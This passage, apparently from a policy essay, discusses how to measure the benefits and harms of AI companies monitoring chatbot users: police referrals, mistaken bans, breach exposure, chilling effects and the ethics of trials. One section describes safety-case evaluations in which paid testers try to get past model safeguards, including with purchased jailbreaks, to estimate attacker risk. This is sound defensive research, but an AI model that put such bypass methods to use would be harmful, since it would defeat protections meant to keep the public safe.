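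The replay can include only misuse that somebody eventually discovered. Cases that the company found by searching old logs will make old logs look useful, while misuse that only a longer record could have revealed will be missing from the sample. Adding cases that police or victims brought to the company would reduce this bias. The replay is also accurate only if people would behave the same way under the shorter limit. Someone who knew that the company deleted everything after 30 days might spread their requests over several months.

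### Following referrals to the police and courts

OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to the police in one quarter, few enough for someone to follow every one. The company could give each referral a number and ask the police force a short set of questions: whether officers already knew about the person, whether they learned anything new from the report, whether they found a weapon or other preparations outside the chat, and what they did. A year later, an independent researcher could check the court records and ask about any further violence. An outside institute should hold the answers, so that OpenAI doesn't also acquire its users' criminal and medical histories.

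Even 200 cases allow only a rough estimate. If police found real preparations for violence in ten of them, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 9%. Some police forces will never answer, especially abroad, and the company must report those cases as unknown instead of leaving them out.

Since a successful intervention and a false alarm can both end without an attack, the company also needs a comparison group. The natural choice is the users whom reviewers nearly reported. If several of them later committed violence, the reporting threshold is too high. But following them means checking police records on people the company decided not to report, which is a serious intrusion. An institute with legal authority could match the names against those records and publish only totals.

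### Rare catastrophic misuse

Developers have no cases to count of someone starting a pandemic with an engineered virus, and no acceptable way to run a trial. They have to measure the benefit indirectly, by testing how hard it is to get past the safeguards and working out how that difficulty would affect an attacker.

A developer should first test whether the model can help with the kind of attack monitoring is meant to prevent, because if it can't, monitoring prevents no such attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability from arguments that safeguards control it.

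If the model does have the ability, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, recommends five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Developers should first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, and second, describe the safeguards. Third, they should gather evidence, including from testers who try to break through the safeguards. Fourth, they should plan to repeat the tests, and fifth, decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute also recommends that outside organisations gather or assess some of the evidence.

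*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn the testers' effort into a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks attempting large-scale harm.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Paid testers then try to get the answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long they take to get each one. Testers may make the requests in any order and do anything a novice could, including buying a jailbreak (a method of getting round the safeguards) from a criminal market. They get bonuses for succeeding and should own no shares in the developer.

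Real bans would repeatedly interrupt this test, so testers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The developer then feeds these times into a formula for yearly harm:

*expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance that an attempt succeeds*

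The average covers attackers with different amounts of patience. Safeguards reduce the average by using up attackers' time. If an attacker must spend two months evading the safeguards for every month of useful help, a three-month attempt with the protected model succeeds only as often as a one-month attempt with the unprotected one. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| Time the attacker invests | Share of attempts | Chance of success without AI | With unprotected AI | With protected AI |
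|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 0.136% | 0.86% | 0.192% |

With 50 attempts a year, the unprotected model adds about 0.36 successful attacks a year to the number expected without AI, while the protected model adds about 0.03, or one every 36 years. The developer could isolate the contribution of bans and identity checks by setting the time penalty to zero and seeing how much the protected model's figure rises.

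Most of the inputs are guesses by experts, who estimate the number of attempts, the time attackers are willing to spend, the damage from a success and the chance of success without AI. They also estimate the chance of success with an unprotected model, partly from tests of its abilities. Only the time needed to get past the safeguards comes mainly from measurement, and the developer has to extrapolate it beyond what the testers did. The penalty for a ban also needs some expert judgement, because testers can't legally try methods such as using a stolen passport.

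These guesses matter as much as the measurements. If there are 500 attempts a year instead of 50, the protected model adds 0.28 attacks a year instead of 0.03. If 20% of attackers persist for a year instead of 10%, and correspondingly fewer give up after a month, the added risk nearly doubles. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That is reasonable for comparing two sets of safeguards using the same guesses, since errors in the number of attempts or the damage cancel out, but much less reassuring when a developer uses the result to declare a model safe enough to release.

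The method can also show how quickly a developer must react when a safeguard fails. In one simulation with example values, the risk passed the acceptable limit three months after the appearance of a jailbreak that worked on every request. A developer that could fix the problem within a month would have had time. The method doesn't help with harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

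### Counting the costs to users

A company can measure much of the harm that monitoring does to users more easily than the benefit, because most of that harm shows up in the company's own records.

Based on appeals, Anthropic could have made anywhere from 42,000 to about 1.2 million mistaken bans in the first half of 2026. Independent reviewers could narrow this range greatly by examining a random sample of 2,000 of the 11.4 million bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they judged 60 of the 2,000 mistaken, the estimated total would be about 340,000, with a range of roughly 260,000 to 430,000. Similar samples would give separate estimates for people wrongly warned, restricted or reported to the police.

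The number of conversations that staff read is even easier to count, because the review software has to load each one. The most informative figure would be the number of people whose conversations staff opened for each confirmed case of serious misuse. If staff opened the conversations of 500,000 people and confirmed 5,000 cases, that figure would be 100 people per confirmed case.

Exposure to a breach depends on how much a company stores and for how long:

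*expected number of people exposed = people on file × years of storage × yearly chance of a breach*

If a company collects passports from one million people, keeps them for three years and has a 1% chance each year of losing them all, the expected number of people exposed is 30,000. Deleting the passports after 30 days cuts that number to about 800. The 1% is a guess, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on it.

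Other parties can also get the data without stealing it. According to Brinsa, a bidder in a bankruptcy has offered $10 million for a package that includes the chatbot app Character.AI and its users' chat histories, and the deal depends on transferring the records without asking the users again. An estimate of exposure that covers only hacking would miss such sales.

### People who stop asking

Some of the harm from monitoring never appears in a company's records because people decide not to ask certain questions. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes chatbot users censor themselves and avoid some of the most valuable uses. He doesn't measure how often this happens. The best measurements of this effect come from the weeks and months after Snowden's leaks about the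 NSA in June 2013.

Penney (2016), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose them from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the Snowden leaks to 2.25 million afterwards. Penney reports a drop of about 19.5%, though his two averages give 19.0%.

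A fall in the average could simply continue an existing decline, so Penney also fitted an equation that separates the long-term trend from a sudden change:

*monthly views = starting level + trend × month + sudden change after June 2013 + change in trend × months since June 2013 + remainder*

With all 48 articles included, monthly views suddenly fell by about 995,000, and the trend didn't change significantly. But the article on Hamas had drawn huge numbers of readers in two of the 32 months because of wars in Gaza. When Penney excluded it, monthly views suddenly fell by about 694,000, or 24%, and the trend turned from a gain of about 41,000 views each month to a loss of about 26,000. The evidence for an immediate fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a lasting one, which depends on excluding a single article.

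Penney had no true control group because the news reached everyone at once. He partly made up for this by comparing the terrorism articles with other security-related articles and with Wikipedia's most popular ones. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks and exaggerated the drop.

Searches on Google fell less. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that American searches for terms likely to interest the government fell by about 5% after the leaks. In ten of America's main trading partners, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". The second result matters more for chatbots because it suggests that surveillance aimed at terrorists may discourage people from seeking help with their health. Tucker couldn't tell from her data whether they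 found help elsewhere.

These studies concern government surveillance and public websites, so the size of the effect on chatbot use could be quite different. The potential loss is large. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through a problem.

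Many users may not have been deterred yet because they don't know about the monitoring. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* found in June 2026 that only 25% of people knew the government could subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy and offers a rival chatbot, so its figures need some caution. In a very small experiment, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), eight participants shared most of the sensitive details in their material without apparent concern. When an on-screen panel pointed out such details, some began to remove them. The panel dealt with privacy in general, not monitoring, but the experiment suggests the chilling effect could grow as people learn more.

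Surveys of people who avoid chatbots are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. According to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026), about half of American adults say they never use one. The most common major reason, which 60% of non-users gave, was lack of interest, so a developer can't assume that monitoring drove all of them away.

An AI company could measure the chilling effect directly by showing a random group of users a clear notice about its monitoring a month before everyone else. It could then use Anthropic's Clio, or a similar tool, to compare how often each group asked about depression, abuse at home or addiction. If 2% of users normally ask about such things in a month, detecting a relative fall of 5% would take about 300,000 users in each group, a small number for ChatGPT or Claude. The chilling effect is therefore much easier to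 measure than the prevention of rare attacks.

Fewer conversations about suicide might mean that people have turned to a doctor, to another chatbot or to nobody, and the developer could use a follow-up survey to find out which. If conversations about violence fell, the notice might have deterred some people from doing harm, which would be a benefit.

### When it is wrong to withhold monitoring

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons why platforms find it hard to run experiments on moderation. Exempting some users exposes other people to harm from those users, and malicious users could exploit the exemption. The people at risk, such as a pensioner who gets a call from a scammer, are often not users, so nobody can ask for their consent.

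The size of the harm depends on the trial. In the example with 1.8 million accounts per group, delaying the check would allow about 70 additional cases of abuse. If the abuse is spam, that harm is small compared with the benefit of learning whether millions of people need to hand over their passports, but no company should accept it if the abuse is the sexual exploitation of children.

A company should never ignore a credible threat to someone's life or stop hash-matching uploads against known abuse images just to preserve a comparison group. Hash-matching burdens innocent users very little, so there is little need to test its benefit, and a trial without it would risk serious harm.

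Withholding a safeguard from a comparison group is much easier to defend when the safeguard is new, its benefit is uncertain and it burdens users. A universal passport check meets all three conditions, and the comparison group would keep every existing safeguard. If the company can't introduce the check everywhere at once, choosing the order at random does no extra harm. An outside panel should watch the results and end the trial early if one group suffers clearly more harm.

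Skipping the trial can also harm people. If a company requires a passport from every user and the check doesn't prevent misuse, the company has shut out people without documents and collected data that thieves could steal, and it may never find out that the check had no benefit.

### What a company should publish

Most of these figures reveal nothing that would help an attacker. Where the details of a test would, an outside auditor can see them and the company can publish the result. Every six months, it should report:

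- flags, reviews, warnings, bans and police referrals for each type of misuse, with linked accounts counted as one operator;
- precision from random samples, and the miss rate from planted accounts, with the number of accounts in each test;
- the method that first found each serious case, and the age of the oldest record that investigators needed;
- the results of every staged rollout, including those that found no effect, with any sign that users moved elsewhere;
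- referrals that reviewers considered and rejected, and what the police did with those they received, including the cases where nobody knows;
- the number of people whose conversations staff read, and the estimated number of people wrongly banned;
- how many identity documents and flagged chats it holds, how long it keeps them, and who else obtained them;
- any change in harmless but sensitive conversations after it announced new monitoring;
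- for catastrophic misuse, the risk estimate with every expert guess marked as a guess, and the result when each guess is ten times higher or lower.
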